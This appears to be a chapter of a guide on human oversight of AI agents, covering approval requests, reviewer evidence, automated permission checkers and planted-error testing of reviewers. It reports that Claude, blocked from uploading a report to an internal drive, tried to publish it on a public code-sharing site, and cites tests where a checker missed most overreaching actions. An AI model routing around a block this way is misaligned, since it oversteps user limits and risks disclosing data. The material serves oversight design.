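Some actions cannot wait in a drafts folder because later steps depend on them. For example, an agent may have to pay a deposit before it can book the rest of a trip. A person should approve each such payment separately.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require reviewers to write down their reasons before they approve or reject. Unless reviewers paste the same sentence every time, this slows them down and leaves better evidence than a click.

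The number of approval requests has to stay small. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's tool calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and only those calls needed approval, a person would receive eight requests per 1,000 calls. If the company added a request after every minor incident, reviewers might soon approve requests by habit.

Each request for permission can also stop the work for a long time. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes unattended runs in which most actions go ahead automatically. When an action needs permission, the request waits until someone opens the session and answers it, so a run that stops at 11 p.m. may do nothing until morning. IMDA advises refusing the action by default if no supervisor can be reached. That is safer than allowing it, though refusal can also do harm, for instance if the agent was about to renew a patient's prescription.

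### Let unrelated work continue

The company can reduce waiting by pausing only the steps that depend on the decision, as Nannini and colleagues suggest. While the letters for one vacancy are on hold, the hiring agent can start scoring applications for another.

The software then has to track which steps depend on which, and some work may go to waste. If the manager discovers that the agent confused people with the same name in the first vacancy, the agent may have repeated the mistake in the second, and someone will have to check both.

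A blocked agent may also try another way to get the same result. Anthropic reports that when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode's automated check stopped it. A refusal should therefore cover the effect the company wants to prevent, in this case disclosure of the report, not just the particular tool call.

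### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the agent's summary. For a rejected candidate, this means the application and saved copies of any web pages the agent used. For a payment, it means the invoice and the bank details the company already had on file.

Anthropic applied a similar principle to auto mode's check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the check worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Human reviewers may react differently, but a company could try showing them the source documents before the agent's reasons.

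IMDA warns against giving reviewers long logs or raw data, and recommends short requests that make the risk clear. The manager's screen could show the score, the two or three facts that most affected it and a link to each source. She would then only need to open the sources she doubted.

She also needs to see some of the cases the agent left out. The software should choose these at random, because the agent could overlook the same errors again if it made the selection. A random sample of 40 of the 380 rejected applications would probably miss all five wrongful rejections in the earlier example. If the agent had wrongly rejected 25 people, the chance of missing them all would be only about 6 per cent. A sample with no wrongful rejections is therefore good evidence against a widespread fault but weak evidence against a rare one. Combining samples from several vacancies would help to detect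 rare faults.

Reviewers need time and authority as much as information. An article on the legal-publishing site Mondaq argues that companies should ask whether the reviewer is fit for the role, as well as whether the AI is fit for its purpose. It points out that a reviewer may be free to reject any item but have several hundred to clear by the end of the day, which leaves her little authority in practice. A company could leave rejected items out of her productivity figures and have someone who does not depend on the agent's output settle disputes.

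The reviewer must also know the subject. IMDA gives the example of someone who has an agent write software but lacks the engineering skill to judge the result. This problem may grow, because agents often take over the entry-level tasks that future reviewers would have learned from.

### Can an automated checker replace the reviewer?

An automated checker can examine every tool call without getting tired, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But its performance depends heavily on the cases used to test it. After Anthropic improved auto mode with help from the safety company Apollo Research, the checker missed 7 per cent of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12 per cent.

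An independent test produced a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous instructions in 128 scenarios. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81 per cent) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. The figures imply that 51 of the 115 were never checked, because auto mode does not check some kinds of action, such as edits to files inside the project.

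Ji and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult and published their results in April, before Anthropic's later improvements, so 81 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use today. The result still shows why a company should test a checker on its own kind of work, since a hiring company, for example, would learn little from a test about deleted databases.

An automated checker, however good, could not meet Article 14 alone, because the article calls for oversight by "natural persons". It could be one of the measures the provider builds in under paragraph 3, but people would still need to understand what it covers and be able to act on its alerts. IMDA likewise treats automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents, as a complement to human oversight.

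The company has to decide how cautious the checker should be. Auto mode's check has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose the same rates applied to the hiring agent's 1,100 tool calls and nearly all of the calls were harmless. If a person took over the second stage, she would receive about 94 false alarms per vacancy. If both stages stayed automated, she would receive about four, but more dangerous actions would get past the checker. The company could send her only the alerts about irreversible actions and leave the rest to the automated second stage.

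The reviewer may treat everything without an alert as safe, so the company can give her a random sample of actions that the checker allowed, mixed with the ones it flagged. She also needs the power to change the checker's rules when she finds a mistake, or it will keep letting similar cases through.

### Measure the review

A company can count approvals automatically, but it also needs to know how often reviewers are right. The most direct method is to plant errors and see how many they stop. These measures are useful together:

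| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors stopped, divided by planted errors shown | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| False-alarm rate | Sound items rejected, divided by sound items shown | Someone must first establish that the items are sound |
| Time per item | Time between opening an item and deciding | A reviewer may open a file without reading it |
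| Override rate | Items rejected or changed, divided by items reviewed | It also depends on the quality of the agent's work |
| Load per reviewer | Items each person reviews in a day | Some items take much longer than others |

AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person took. The company can calculate the override rate from these records, but to calculate the catch rate it also needs to know which items were faulty.

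### Plant errors safely

Under AESIA's guide, the provider builds a "forced error" mode and the deployer uses it to test and train staff. AESIA wants this mode available only in test environments, because a deliberate error in the live system could cause a real error. In its insulin-pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

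People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. A company could approximate normal conditions by running the test on a copy of its live system with realistic cases, which AESIA allows at any time. It could tell reviewers that some batches are tests without saying which ones.

The share of faulty items in the test matters too. If half are faulty, reviewers will probably look harder than they do in normal work. But if only 1 in 100 is faulty, the company needs 5,000 items to include 50 errors. At 1 in 20 it needs 1,000, which may be a workable compromise.

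The errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including omissions. For the hiring agent, they could include a strong candidate among the rejections and a score based on someone else's web page. If nobody catches a certain type of error, the company should check whether reviewers had any way to notice it on the screen. If they had none, more training would not help.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 80 per cent, but a different set of 50 errors might have given a higher or lower result. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values:

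(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent, so the company could not claim on this evidence that its reviewers catch at least three-quarters of such errors. If the reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 85 per cent.

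The formula assumes that the results are independent, so if only two or three people did all the reviewing, it would understate the uncertainty about reviewers in general. Small numbers also make it hard to compare individuals. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 errors has an interval from 49 to 94 per cent, so she may be no better than a colleague who catches 6.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose reviewers caught 29 of the 30 errors in the shortlisted applications and 11 of the 20 wrongful rejections. They would still have caught 80 per cent of the 50 errors overall, but only 55 per cent of the ones that do the most harm to candidates.

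The test must also include sound items. Suppose the reviewers reject 12 of 150 sound items, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent. If 1 in 100 of the agent's real items is faulty, then out of 1,000 items the reviewers would stop 8 faulty ones, miss 2 and reject about 79 sound ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to recheck the rejected items and how much harm the 2 missed items could do.

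### Why a low override rate proves little

IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, and says that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the agent works well. The rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = share of faulty items × catch rate + share of sound items × false-alarm rate

The reviewers in this table each handle 1,000 items and have an override rate of 2 per cent.

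| | Faulty items | Faulty items rejected | Sound items rejected | Faulty items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good agent, reviewer who rejects the wrong items | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An organisation can learn more from the override rate by comparing it with the results of a planted-error test. Reviewers who rejected 8 per cent of sound items in the test can be expected to override about 8 per cent of the agent's work even if all of it is sound. If they override only 1 per cent in practice, they are probably less strict in their daily work than in the test, or the test items looked more suspicious than real ones.

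Response times need similar care. A median of four minutes can hide a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item in the morning and approves the last 30 in a single minute. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, since their oversight may have a problem. But a reviewer who rejects far more than her colleagues may be the only one reading the files, so the company should examine the rejected items before correcting her.

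Workload affects all these results. A reviewer who has six hours a day and spends ten minutes on each item can review 36 items. If the agent delivers 50, she must either let a backlog grow or cut her time to about seven minutes per item. A test at 36 items a day would be a poor guide to what she catches at 50.

The company also needs to repeat the test when the agent changes. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a fresh review, such as a new model, a modified tool or a decline in performance. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one, but they may be of kinds that reviewers have not learned to look for.
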